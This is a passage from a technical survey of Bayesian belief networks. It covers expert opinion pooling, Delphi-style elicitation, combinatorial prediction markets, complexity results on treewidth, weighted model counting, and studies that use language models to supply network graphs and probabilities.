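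The linear pool avoids this distortion because, when computing the probability of B given A, it gives more weight to the expert who thinks A more probable. The result is (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.72, compared with 0.6 for the simple average. The weights depend on how probable each expert thinks the parents' values are, and computing those probabilities in a large network is itself an inference problem. Pennock and Wellman used this to prove that computing even one table entry for the linear pool is NP-hard, even when all the experts use the same graph.

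Always drawing arcs from cause to effect fixes their direction, but the combined probabilities can still fall outside the experts' range. In the example, the error in B's probability comes from multiplying the experts' disagreement about A by their disagreements about B when A is present or absent. If discussion halved all these disagreements, the error would fall from 0.105 to about 0.026. Averaging tables is therefore safer after a discussion than before one.

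### Agreeing on one network

The Delphi method is a way to organise such a discussion. Group members first answer alone and anonymously. A facilitator then shows them one another's answers, or a summary, and they revise their own over one or more further rounds. This makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the rest. The facilitator usually combines the final answers with equal weights.

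BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is a web platform that applies a looser version of Delphi to a whole belief network (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020). IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for its early development. The intended users are analysts with no training in belief networks. They work through six steps: exploring the problem, choosing variables, drawing arcs, filling in tables, trying the network on scenarios, and writing a report. At each step, group members must publish their own attempt before seeing anyone else's. They then move at their own pace, because several formal rounds for each step would take too long.

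The facilitator either merges the members' networks into a group network or adopts one member's network. Adopting one member's network keeps all its independences. Pennock and Wellman's theorem does not rule this out, because the choice can depend on how the members rate one another's work as well as on their probabilities. But the group then loses whatever only the other members knew.

Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested the BARD platform on 256 people. They randomly assigned 198 to 25 teams that used BARD and asked the other 58 to work alone, with Google's office software and some training in calculating probabilities by hand. Over five weeks, the participants wrote reports on three problems, including Kernel Error, which involves two possible causes of the same evidence, and Cyberattack, which involves pieces of evidence that are not independent. Markers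 gave points for correct answers and for specific observations that justified them.

| Problem | Points available | Mean score, individuals | Mean score, BARD teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The teams' advantage on each problem was very large, between 1.4 and 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores. About half the participants in each group dropped out, but Korb and colleagues saw no sign that the advantage grew as people left. Because the markers could recognise BARD's report template, the experimenters disguised some reports as coming from the other group, which made no detectable difference to the scores.

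The trial does not show how much of the advantage came from working in a group, since no teams worked without BARD. In an earlier experiment, people who worked alone with BARD earned 48 percent of the points and a control group earned 32 percent. In the later trial, the teams earned 41 percent and their controls 17 percent. Korb and colleagues take the wider gap as a sign that teamwork helped. But the gap widened because the controls did worse, and the two experiments differed in how they recruited and paid people. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which people improved their own graphs after seeing graphs that others had supposedly just drawn for the same problem, although the experimenters had selected the graphs they saw.

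These results don't show whether discussion produces better probabilities than averaging the experts' probability tables. In the main trial, teams were given the probabilities in each problem, so they had no estimates of their own to combine. The developers also wrote problems that suit belief networks.

### Markets that share one network

A prediction market can combine opinions without asking anyone for a complete network. Traders buy securities that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the market's probability for the event. In a design by the economist Robin Hanson, a program called a market maker is always ready to trade, and its prices form a joint distribution over all the events. A trader who changes this distribution from $p$ to $p'$ gains

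$$b \ln \frac{p'(\omega)}{p(\omega)}$$

if $\omega$ turns out to be the true combination, where $b$ sets the size of the stakes. With $b$ at $100, raising an event's probability from 0.3 to 0.5 earns $51 if the event happens and loses $34 if it doesn't. Traders who care only about their expected gain on that trade do best to move the price to their own probability.

In a combinatorial market, traders can also bet on how events are related, for example by changing the probability of A given B without changing the probability of B. But Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that computing exact prices is #P-hard, even if every bet has the form "A or B", where either event may be negated.

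Their proof turns a formula with two variables per clause into a series of bets. Hanson's market maker gives every combination of outcomes a weight, and the price of a combination is its weight divided by the total weight. For each clause, a trader buys enough shares to multiply the weight of every combination that satisfies the clause by $2^N$, where $N$ is the number of events. After $k$ clauses, each combination that satisfies the whole formula has weight $2^{kN}$. The other combinations together weigh so little that dividing the total weight by $2^{kN}$ and rounding down gives the number of solutions.

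The formula $(a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor b)$ has two variables and two clauses. The two combinations with $b$ true satisfy both clauses and have weight 16, and the other two satisfy one clause and have weight 4. The total is 40, and 40/16 rounds down to 2, the number of solutions. The total follows from the prices, so a program that computed prices quickly could also count solutions quickly. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result to a wider family of market makers.

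The market maker can avoid this problem by storing its prices in a belief network and restricting the bets. When a trader buys shares in an event, the market maker multiplies the probability of every combination in which the event happens by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities. Pennock and Xia (2012), in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, point out that this is a logarithmic pool of the market's distribution with one that represents the bet. A trade therefore preserves and loses the same kinds of independence as logarithmic pooling does. If A and B are independent causes of C, even a bet on C alone can make them dependent, so the graph must have an arc between every two parents of the same variable. Any bet on variables within a single clique then leaves the graph unchanged, and the market maker can update its prices quickly if the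 cliques are small.

Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, built such a market on a clique tree. For each trader, they added a second tree of the same shape that records what the trader would own under each combination of outcomes. The program uses this tree to find the trader's worst case and limits the next bet so that the trader cannot go broke. In their example, Joe starts with 10 units of currency and raises an event's probability from 0.65 to 0.8. He will have 10.45 if the event happens and 8.79 if it doesn't, so he can use the guaranteed 8.79 for further bets before the outcome is known.

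Earlier combinatorial markets listed every combination of outcomes and could handle only about 20 related yes/no events. Sun and colleagues tested their method on random networks of up to 960 variables. It handled a treewidth of 10 easily and slowed noticeably at 20, while the number of variables made little difference. They also simulated a market on ALARM, the 37-variable anaesthesia network, which has a treewidth of 4. At eight trades a minute, the program rejected 4 percent because it was still processing an earlier trade. The simulated traders bet at random, so these tests measure speed and not the accuracy of the prices.

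A trader who thinks two variables in different cliques are related cannot fully express this, because the program has to replace the bet's result with the closest distribution that fits the graph. Whoever draws the graph therefore limits what information the market can collect from traders. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes algorithms that let traders supply the graph as well as the numbers, for thousands of related events. The team's first public market was smaller, with about 100 questions open at a time and 300 users a month, according to *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016), the slides of a 2013 talk.

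Approximate inference is riskier in a market than in a diagnostic program. If approximation makes the price of "A" differ from the total price of "A and B" and "A without B", a trader can buy the cheaper side, sell the more expensive one and make a guaranteed profit. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) warns that such errors can cost the market maker a large or even infinite amount.

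## Which networks can be computed exactly, 2002 to 2026

Clique trees, and the markets built on them, are fast only on networks with a small treewidth. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) argued in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this limit applies to every inference program that has to accept any probability tables, not only to clique trees. Their argument relied on a conjecture that was shown to be false in 2026. A different proof, for a closely related kind of model, still holds.

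### The treewidth lower bound

The argument starts from constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing values for variables so that certain pairs of values are compatible. An example is colouring a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. We can represent such a problem as a graph by drawing a line between every two variables that share a constraint. Dániel Marx proved in 2007 that the time needed to solve these problems grows steeply with the treewidth of the graph, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture from the first section that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

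Kwisthout and colleagues extended Marx's result to belief networks with a reduction similar to Cooper's:

1. Each variable of the constraint problem becomes a node without parents, and all its values are equally likely.
2. Each constraint becomes a yes/no node with two parents. It is certain to be true if the parents' values are compatible and certain to be false if they aren't.
3. AND nodes join the constraint nodes. The last AND node has a probability above zero exactly when the problem has a solution.

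For four countries in a ring and three colours, 18 of the 81 colourings are valid, so the last node is true with probability 18/81, or about 0.22.

Cooper could join his clauses in any order. Here a bad order would tie distant parts of the graph together and raise the treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues therefore build a tree of cliques first and arrange the AND nodes along it, which raises the treewidth by at most three. A fast program for networks of a given treewidth would then also solve constraint problems of about the same treewidth. They conclude that the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails if some algorithm can decide, for every network, whether a probability is above zero in time

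$$f(G)\cdot N^{\,o(w/\log w)}$$

Here $G$ is the moral graph, $w$ is its treewidth, $N$ is the length of the network's description and $f$ is any computable function. The exponent is any function that grows more slowly than $w/\log w$. A clique tree needs an exponent of about $w+1$ when the variables have many values, so the method is close to optimal if the hypothesis holds.

### What survives the refutation of the hypothesis

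The theorem is only that a fast algorithm would make the hypothesis false. OpenAI has now refuted the hypothesis, so the theorem is still correct but no longer rules out any algorithm.

In a yes/no network with few parents per variable, the question of whether a probability is above zero can be translated into a 3-SAT formula of proportional length. New algorithms can therefore answer it in less than exponential time in principle, but they make no practical difference. Computing an exact probability still requires counting solutions.

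In the 2008 paper *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012) proved that inference is not easy on any family of graphs with growing treewidth, under two assumptions that do not include the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their variables have only two values, whereas Marx's later proof needs the number of values per variable to grow with the graph.

The proof uses minors of a graph, which are the graphs left after deleting nodes or lines and merging neighbours. A program that can do inference on a graph can also do it on any of the graph's minors. It gives each deleted line a table of ones, which has no effect, and each merged pair a table that forces the two variables to agree. Every planar graph (one that can be drawn without crossing lines) is a minor of some square grid, and Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour had proved that every square grid is a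 minor of all graphs with large enough treewidth. Inference on planar graphs is NP-hard, so it is also hard on any family of graphs with growing treewidth, unless the treewidth needed is so large that translating the planar problem takes too long.

In 2008, this was a real possibility. The best known bound guaranteed a $g \times g$ grid only at a treewidth of about $2^{g^5}$, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues had to assume that a treewidth of some fixed power of $g$ is enough. *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem* (Chekuri and Chuzhoy, 2013) proved this assumption with a power of 98. *Towards Tight(er) Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem* (Chuzhoy and Tan, 2019) reduced the power to 9, and *A Polynomial-Time Sixth-Power Excluded Grid Theorem* (Hajiaghayi, November 2026) reduced it to 6.

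The only remaining assumption is a stronger form of P ≠ NP that also rules out algorithms given advice for each input length. The proof needs this stronger form because the translation uses a list of steps for finding the grid in each graph. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also had a sharper bound based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that bound no longer holds up. The remaining bound shows that the running time must grow faster than any power of the treewidth, which is weaker than showing exponential growth.

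Their theorem is about undirected models, in which any line of the graph can have any table of non-negative numbers. In a belief network, the arrows restrict the tables. Kwisthout and colleagues left open whether some arrangement of arrows could make inference easy despite a large treewidth.

A builder is unlikely to get a small treewidth by luck. Gao (2012), in *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference*, analysed two-layer networks in which each finding has $d$ causes picked at random. The treewidth almost certainly grows in proportion to the number of diseases once the number of findings per disease exceeds

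$$\frac{\ln 2}{d\ln 3-\ln(1+2^d)}$$

For ten causes per finding this is 0.17, while QMR-DT has about 7.6 findings per disease. The comparison is rough because experts do not pick causes at random and because only a patient's positive findings make inference in QMR-DT hard. A patient with 36 positive findings has about 0.07 per disease, a ratio that Gao's theorem does not cover.

### Variables with many values

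Parameterised complexity is the study of how running time depends on some feature $k$ of the input, such as treewidth, separately from the input's length $N$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k)\cdot N^c$, with $c$ independent of $k$. Inference in networks of yes/no variables is fixed-parameter tractable for treewidth, because inference with a clique tree takes about $n \cdot 2^{w+1}$ steps for $n$ variables and treewidth $w$. With $d$ values per variable, it takes about $n \cdot d^{w+1}$ steps. If $d$ has no fixed limit, it can grow with $N$, and the treewidth then appears in the exponent of $N$.

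Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, proved that this is probably unavoidable, even if $k$ is the total number of variables. They used the first section's problem of finding a group of mutual friends in a social network. The belief network has one variable for each member of the group, which holds a person's name, and yes/no variables that check that every two of these people are friends. A small group needs few variables, but some of them have as many values as the social network has members. With the group's size as the parameter, finding the group is complete for a class called W[1], and theorists believe that the hardest problems in this class are not fixed-parameter tractable. This belief is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it could be true even if the hypothesis is false.

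The number of values each variable can take also matters in practice. Experts filling in ranked nodes often asked for seven values instead of five. In a clique of ten variables, using seven makes the table 29 times as large.

Earlier sections described ways to save memory by running longer. Another result by Bodlaender and colleagues suggests that there is a limit to this. If a conjecture by Pilipczuk and Wrochna holds and variables can have any number of values, a program that runs in time $N^{g(w)}$ for some function $g$ cannot keep its memory within $f(w)\cdot N^c$ for a fixed $c$. The result doesn't apply to yes/no networks, where a clique tree stays within both limits.

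### Inference as weighted counting

The theorems about treewidth concern algorithms that must work for any probabilities the expert supplies. Kwisthout and Bodlaender (2009), in *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference*, point out that in the extreme case where no variable's probabilities depend on its parents' values, inference is trivial on any graph. Real probability tables are rarely like that, but many contain zeros or repeated entries that a program can exploit.

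In 2002 Adnan Darwiche proposed doing inference by translating the network into a logical formula, the reverse of the translation Cooper had used to prove that inference is hard. *On Probabilistic Inference by Weighted Model Counting* (Chavira and Darwiche, 2008) describes the method. The formula has one logical variable for each value of each network variable, and one for each table entry. Its clauses require every network variable to have exactly one value, and make an entry's variable true exactly when the variables for its matching values are all true. Every satisfying assignment corresponds to one combination of values. If each true entry variable has the entry as its weight, the product of these weights is the combination's probability.

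A weighted model counter adds these products over all assignments that agree with the evidence. In Chavira and Darwiche's example, a network of three variables has 12 combinations of values, two of which agree with the evidence. Their weights are 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, so the probability of the evidence is 0.02.

Counters use techniques from SAT solvers to avoid listing the assignments. One is to look for a variable whose value splits the formula into separate parts. Take the formula

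$$(a \lor b \lor c)\land(\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor c)\land(a \lor d \lor e)\land(\lnot a \lor \lnot d \lor e)$$

Once $a$ has a value, what remains splits into two parts, one involving only $b$ and $c$ and the other only $d$ and $e$. Each part has three solutions, so there are nine for each value of $a$ and 18 in total. *Performing Bayesian Inference by Weighted Model Counting* (Sang, Beame and Kautz, 2005) does inference with a counter of this kind, which also stores the counts of parts it has already solved.

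Zeros help because once the counter has chosen values that lead to a zero, it can skip every combination that contains them. Repeated entries in the same table can share one logical variable, which shortens the formula.

Pathfinder is faster to compute because many of its table entries are 0 or 1 and many others repeat. The version that researchers use for testing has 97,851 entries, and 56 percent of them are 0 or 1. The rest at first needed 42,946 logical variables, but sharing variables among equal entries reduced this to 2,186. Most of the repetition probably comes from Heckerman's partitions, which saved Nathwani time by letting him give one answer for a whole group of diseases.

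### A compiled example

The counter can also record its steps as an arithmetic circuit, a sequence of additions and multiplications that a program can reuse for later questions. The circuit's inputs are the table entries and an indicator for each value, which is 1 if the evidence allows the value and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the engineer finds out that strong vibration trips the shutdown with probability 0.95 whether or not the machine is hot. Without vibration, heat still matters, and the probabilities are 0.5 with heat and 0.01 without. The shutdown is now independent of heat in one context, when the machine vibrates, but not in the other. The graph cannot represent this, because the arc from heat to shutdown has to stay. The circuit can, because it needs to consider heat only in the branch without vibration. After a shutdown, with heat and vibration unobserved, it computes the following:

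| Step | Worn bearing | Sound bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Without vibration, average over heat | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.353 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108 |
| Average over vibration | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.353 = 0.8306 | 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.108 = 0.1922 |
| Multiply by the prior | 0.1 × 0.8306 = 0.08306 | 0.9 × 0.1922 = 0.17298 |

The probability of wear is 0.08306 / 0.25604, or about 0.32. These steps take ten multiplications, while the naive sum takes 24. (If someone had measured the heat, the vibration branch would need one more factor for that evidence.)

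A second pass through the circuit, from the output back to the inputs, computes the derivative of the output with respect to each switch. For the "worn" switch the derivative is 0.08306, the joint probability of wear and a shutdown. The same pass gives the derivative for every other value, so two passes are enough to update all the variables.

### Times on networks that defeat clique trees

Chavira and Darwiche tested a program on networks generated from logical descriptions, such as the rules of the game Mastermind. For each of 31 sets of evidence, the program computed the probability of the evidence and updated the probabilities of every variable.

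| Network | Variables in the largest clique | Time to compile | Average time per set of evidence | Average time with a clique tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mastermind 04–08–03 | 26 | 1 minute | 0.05 s | 57 s |
| mastermind 10–08–03 | 54 | 3 minutes | 0.7 s | failed |
| blockmap 22–03 | 104 | 61 minutes | 4.7 s | failed |
| students 06–24 | 233 | 33 minutes | 13 s | failed |

A full table for 233 yes/no variables would have about $10^{70}$ entries, so treewidth is a poor guide to the difficulty of networks like these. But they are unusually favourable, because nearly all their probabilities are 0 or 1. The share of such probabilities is 91 percent in another of the student networks and under 1 percent in ALARM, the anaesthesia network, which is still easy because its treewidth is small.

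Expert networks often fall in between. A version of MUNIN, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, has 1,041 variables, and about 65 percent of its entries are 0 or 1. It failed to compile when the program used only the zeros. When the program also used shared entries, with other refinements and a faster computer, the network compiled in nine minutes and then took half a second per set of evidence. Several artificial networks in the same tests never compiled. In the worst case the circuit's size is still exponential in the treewidth, and a builder usually has to try compiling a network to find out whether it will work.

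In *An Improved CNF Encoding Scheme for Probabilistic Inference*, Bart, Koriche and colleagues later shortened the translated formula further by leaving the most frequent probability in each table implicit.

### Variables with many parents

With a noisy-OR, the expert doesn't have to fill in a huge table, but some programs build the table anyway. In *New Advances in Inference by Recursive Conditioning*, Allen and Darwiche (2012) used two commercial programs, Hugin and Netica, to try to model a yes/no effect with 20 causes, each of which had three values. Both programs ran out of memory at the 17th cause, when the table would have had 258 million entries.

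Allen and Darwiche's own method, recursive conditioning, fixes variables to split the network into parts, splits those parts the same way, and stores results it will need again. It looks up a table entry only after all the parents have values, so it can calculate the entry then from the noisy-OR formula. On one genetics network it needed 132 megabytes, while Hugin's method needed 24,485. Some of the difference may come from the order in which the two methods broke up the network.

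Model counters can use the noisy-OR too. In *Exploiting Causal Independence Using Weighted Model Counting*, Li, Poupart and van Beek (2008) encoded the noisy-OR directly in the formula, which made inference up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier methods. Chavira and Darwiche also report that model counting outperformed quickscore once the program used the evidence during compilation.

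*Bayesian Inference in Treewidth-Bounded Graphical Models Without Indegree Constraints* (Rosenkrantz, Marathe and colleagues, 2014) describes another kind of table that stays manageable with any number of parents. If a variable's probability depends only on how many of its yes/no parents are "yes", then $q$ parents need $q+1$ numbers instead of $2^q$. The parents may also fall into a fixed number of classes, with a separate count for each. Inference then takes polynomial time if the original graph, without added links between the parents of each variable, has small treewidth. For example, a network with a single effect and a hundred independent causes has a treewidth of 1 by this measure and 100 by the usual one.

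Both conditions are necessary. Inference is #P-hard even on a tree if the tables use arbitrary short rules instead of counts, and without a limit on treewidth it remains hard even if every table uses a simple count. QMR-DT meets only the condition on tables. Its links have only five strengths, so the probability of a finding is determined by the number of diseases present in each of five classes. Its diseases and findings form far too many loops to meet the condition on treewidth.

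### Does approximation avoid the problem?

Some cognitive scientists describe perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference, and a common reply to the hardness theorems is that the brain only approximates. In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued that this reply is incomplete because approximation is also intractable when the inputs are unrestricted, so anyone who relies on it has to say which restrictions make it feasible. Dagum and Luby's theorem supports their argument when the task is to approximate the probability of a single variable.

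For MAP, the most probable explanation of a chosen set of variables, the answer depends on what "approximate" means. Kwisthout, in *Treewidth and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations*, distinguishes four goals:

- find an explanation almost as probable as the best one;
- find one that agrees with the best on some of the variables;
- find one of the $k$ best, for a fixed $k$;
- find the best one with high probability, with no guarantee about the answer when the method fails.

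In general, the first three goals are intractable unless P = NP, and the fourth is intractable unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Even guaranteeing the correct value of one variable in the best explanation is NP-hard. Kwisthout also argued that the first three goals require a small treewidth, but that argument relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and is no longer convincing.

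Defenders of approximation can point out that samplers often work well in practice. Kwisthout accepts this and looks for a restriction that would explain it. One candidate is that the best explanation is very probable. Suppose we want the more likely value of one yes/no variable, there is no evidence, and the likelier value has probability $p$. Logic sampling followed by a majority vote picks the wrong value with probability at most $\delta$ after

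$$\frac{1}{(p-1/2)^2}\ln\frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

samples. For $p = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 150, whatever the treewidth. For $p = 0.51$ it is about 15,000. Kwisthout presents this as a hint and not as a general proof. It is also a favourable example, since improbable evidence would force the program to discard most of its samples. The limits on extreme probabilities in Dagum and Luby's algorithm are a restriction of the same kind, and they come with a proof. In both cases the treewidth no longer matters, but the builder has to check that the network and the questions meet the condition.

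### Designing a network for exact inference

If inference is still too slow, the builder can change the network. Kwisthout and colleagues mention the common guideline of limiting the number of parents per variable. This keeps the tables small but does not guarantee a small treewidth. If the arcs in the previous section's 30 × 30 grid run right and down, no variable has more than two parents, yet the treewidth is at least 30.

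The engineer's original bearing network is small enough to show how three typical changes affect the answers. The first is to remove the arc from heat to shutdown, which breaks the loop. The shutdown table then holds probabilities averaged over heat, 0.75 with vibration and 0.11 without. The second is to drop heat as a variable, because nobody will ever measure it, and let wear affect the shutdown directly. The third is to round the 0.01 chance of a shutdown with neither symptom down to zero, which doesn't change the graph but gives a compiler one more case to skip.

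| Version of the network | Wear after a shutdown | Wear after a shutdown with heat | Wear after a shutdown with neither symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.336 | 0.380 | 0.009 |
| No arc from heat to shutdown | 0.281 | 0.577 | 0.009 |
| Heat dropped | 0.336 | cannot be asked | cannot be asked |
| 0.01 rounded to zero | 0.346 | 0.380 | no answer |

Removing the arc causes the largest error when heat and a shutdown occur together, because without it they count as two independent signs of wear. The rounded version is nearly right except when a machine shuts down with neither symptom. That case has probability zero in the network, so the program would have to divide zero by zero.

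Dropping heat does not change any of the remaining answers, but the engineer can no longer recognise the model. It has an arc from wear to shutdown, although the engineer believes that wear acts only through vibration and heat. It also has new entries that the engineer never gave, such as 0.845 for a shutdown with wear and vibration. A builder who fixes the questions in advance should therefore keep the original network for interviews and revisions, and have the computer derive the reduced one from it.

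Intermediate nodes can also reduce computation without changing any answers, if they have enough values. Suppose an effect has ten yes/no causes and depends only on how many are present. A full table for the effect has 2,048 entries. If one new node counts the first five causes and another counts the rest, each has six values, and the three tables total 456 entries. Rosenkrantz and colleagues warn that the new nodes may need many values and that adding them can raise the treewidth above that of the original graph. Counting also works only if the causes are interchangeable. If the expert later decides that one cause is stronger than the others, the builder has to take it out of its group and give it its own arc to the effect.

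## Language models in place of the human expert, 2023 to 2026

A builder who cannot find an expert with time to answer the thousands of questions needed for a belief network can ask a language model, a program trained on a huge collection of text to continue any text it receives. Researchers began trying this around 2023. They usually ask for the graph first and then the table entries, as an interviewer would with a human expert.

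### Asking for the graph

The obvious method is to ask a language model, for every pair of variables, whether one affects the other. This can produce far too many arcs, probably because the model answers each question without seeing its other answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, tried it on Hailfinder, a weather-forecasting network with 56 variables and 66 arcs. Turning the resulting graph into the published one would require adding, removing or reversing 551 arcs, compared with 66 for a graph that started with no arcs.

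Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024), in *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, imitated a Delphi panel with copies of a language model. One copy writes profiles for an odd number of experts with different backgrounds. Each profile goes to a separate copy, which discusses how the variables might affect one another and then lists the arcs. The final graph keeps the arcs that more than half of the experts listed. The experts never see one another's answers, so the procedure is closer to a vote than to Delphi.

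The panel of seven experts, all played by GPT-4, exactly reproduced a network with five arcs. On Hepar II, the liver network, it missed 118 of the 123 arcs and added five wrong ones. Over ten networks it averaged 0.86 errors per published arc, compared with 1 for an empty graph and 0.94 for a rival method that used a single conversation. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

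PromptBN, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, asks for the whole graph at once:

1. The prompt gives each variable's name, description and distribution.
2. The model writes the graph twice, as a list of each variable's parents and as a list of arcs.
3. A program checks that the two versions match and that the arcs form no cycle. If either check fails, it asks again.

If data are available, a second system, ReActBN, revises this graph. A program lists every graph that differs from the current one by a single change and scores each on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each extra probability the graph requires. The program then gives the language model the best candidates, and the model either picks one or ends the search. Ordinary hill climbing, the main baseline, always takes the candidate with the highest score.

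Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 for PromptBN and GPT-4.1 for ReActBN. The table gives the average number of errors over five runs.

| Network | Empty graph | PromptBN, no data | Hill climbing, 100 cases | ReActBN, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Insurance | 52 | 35.6 | 54.0 | 40.2 |
| ALARM | 46 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 35.4 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 75.0 |

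The language model did better than hill climbing on three of the four networks, but hill climbing with 100 cases is a weak baseline because it never beat the empty graph. On Asia and Insurance, the data made PromptBN's graph worse. With 250 cases, ReActBN's errors fell to 1.0 on Asia and 32.4 on Insurance.

A language model can also generate the data from which a network is learned. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) adapts straight simulation by having the language model redraw one or two variables at a time, given the values of the others. An ordinary program then learns a graph from 200 of these generated cases. The method failed on a network whose source described the variables poorly.

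Comparisons of language models with human experts drawing the same graph are hard to find. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) compared a language model with a simulated expert as guides for programs that learn graphs from data. The language model did better by most measures on three networks, including Asia, and worse on two, including ALARM.

### Benchmark networks in the training data

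ALARM has been public since 1989, so a model may have seen its graph in training. Babakov and colleagues tested for this by naming each network's paper and web address and asking the model to list the variables, then the arcs. For ALARM, GPT-4 listed 37 variables, the correct number. Its list covered 86 percent of the real variables and used the spellings in the public file. It also recalled about half of Insurance. Babakov and colleagues left both networks out of their main experiment.

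A language model can recall a network's variables without recalling its graph. GPT-4 listed about 42 arcs for ALARM, and 60 arcs were either missing or wrong, so only about 14 of the 46 real arcs were on its list.

Zhang and colleagues kept these networks and ran their own tests, giving the model only the variables' names, only their descriptions, or everything in a scrambled order. Errors on Hailfinder rose from 77 to between 98 and 120, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model was reasoning rather than remembering. But on ALARM the model made 43.8 errors with the names alone, hardly more than the 41.8 with full information, so the test provides little evidence about the network most likely to be in the training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made only 14.2 errors on ALARM, while seven other models made between 32 and 49. It had no such advantage on Hailfinder, so memory could explain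 its ALARM result.

Zhang and colleagues also tried three recently published networks, which are less likely to be in a language model's training data. PromptBN, working without data, made fewer errors than hill climbing on only one of them. ReActBN beat hill climbing on two and nearly tied on the third.

### Asking for the table entries

Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) reported the largest test of elicited probabilities in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. They gave eight language models the graphs and variable descriptions from 80 published networks and asked for every row of every probability table.

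They asked in two ways: requesting the whole row at once, or asking about each value separately and rescaling the answers to sum to 1. If a model put the probability that a worn bearing causes vibration at 0.84, and the probability that it doesn't at 0.21, the program would divide both by 1.05 to get 0.8 and 0.2. Asking about each value separately gave better tables for seven of the eight models.

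Nafar and colleagues measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and large when one gives a tiny probability to something common in the other. The main baseline gave equal probability to every value in a row. GPT-4o came closest to the published tables, and most of the other models also beat the baseline. When the researchers replaced the variables' names with random ones, the models' answers were hardly better than random numbers, so the models use the content of the question. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their ordinary counterparts.

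Equal probabilities are a low bar, since a network filled with them contains no information. Nafar and colleagues themselves warn that beating this baseline doesn't make a model's numbers fit for medicine or safety engineering. They suggest combining the numbers with data. If the model gives value $i$ a probability of $q_i$ and the data contain $c_i$ cases of it in that row, the new entry is

$$p_i = \frac{\alpha q_i + c_i}{\alpha + \sum_j c_j}$$

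where $\alpha$ is the number of observations that the model's answer counts for. In the main experiment $\alpha$ was one divided by the number of cases in the data. With 100 cases it is 0.01, so the model's answer decides the rows that have no data and barely affects the others. Even so, the model's answers combined with three cases gave better tables than 30 cases alone. With 10,000 cases, the data did best on their own.

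The published tables are an imperfect standard. The collection that the networks come from includes tables based on data, theory, expert opinion and mixtures of these, so a model's answer may match a table that is itself someone's guess. The networks are also public, and Nafar and colleagues cannot rule out that they were in the models' training data. GPT-4o wrote the variable descriptions from the papers that present the networks, so the questions could have included other information from those papers.

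### A survey of imaginary customers

Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, wanted to know what would persuade people in India to consult an Ayurvedic doctor about diabetes. They took a graph of eight variables from psychological theories of health behaviour and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fill in the tables:

1. One request produced 100 imaginary customers of different ages, incomes, occupations and religions.
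2. For every row of every table, the program asked the model to answer as each customer in turn.
3. For each entry, the program dropped the top and bottom 10 percent of the answers, averaged the rest and rescaled the row to sum to 1.

The network needed 99 independent probabilities. The survey took 8,601 requests and two hours, and cost about $6. Rahul and Chowdhury then drew 100,000 simulated cases from the network and re-estimated the tables from them. This step, which they call a refinement, can only add sampling error, because the cases contain no information that was not already in the tables.

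According to the finished network, 84 percent of customers who feel able to follow an Ayurvedic regimen have a strong intention to consult, compared with 53 percent of all customers. Making everyone feel able to follow one would raise that 53 percent only to 54, because in this network most of the gap comes from other differences between confident customers and the rest. A provider who expected 84 percent from building confidence could waste a lot of money, but nobody has checked the 84 or the 54 percent figure against real customers.

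The study has no baseline and no measured error. Its main check compared the network with 11 predictions from the psychological literature, and the network matched seven. The language model was probably trained on that literature, so the matches may show only that it can reproduce the theories. Rahul and Chowdhury call the lack of real-world validation their most fundamental limitation and propose a human survey as a comparison.

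### ANCHOR

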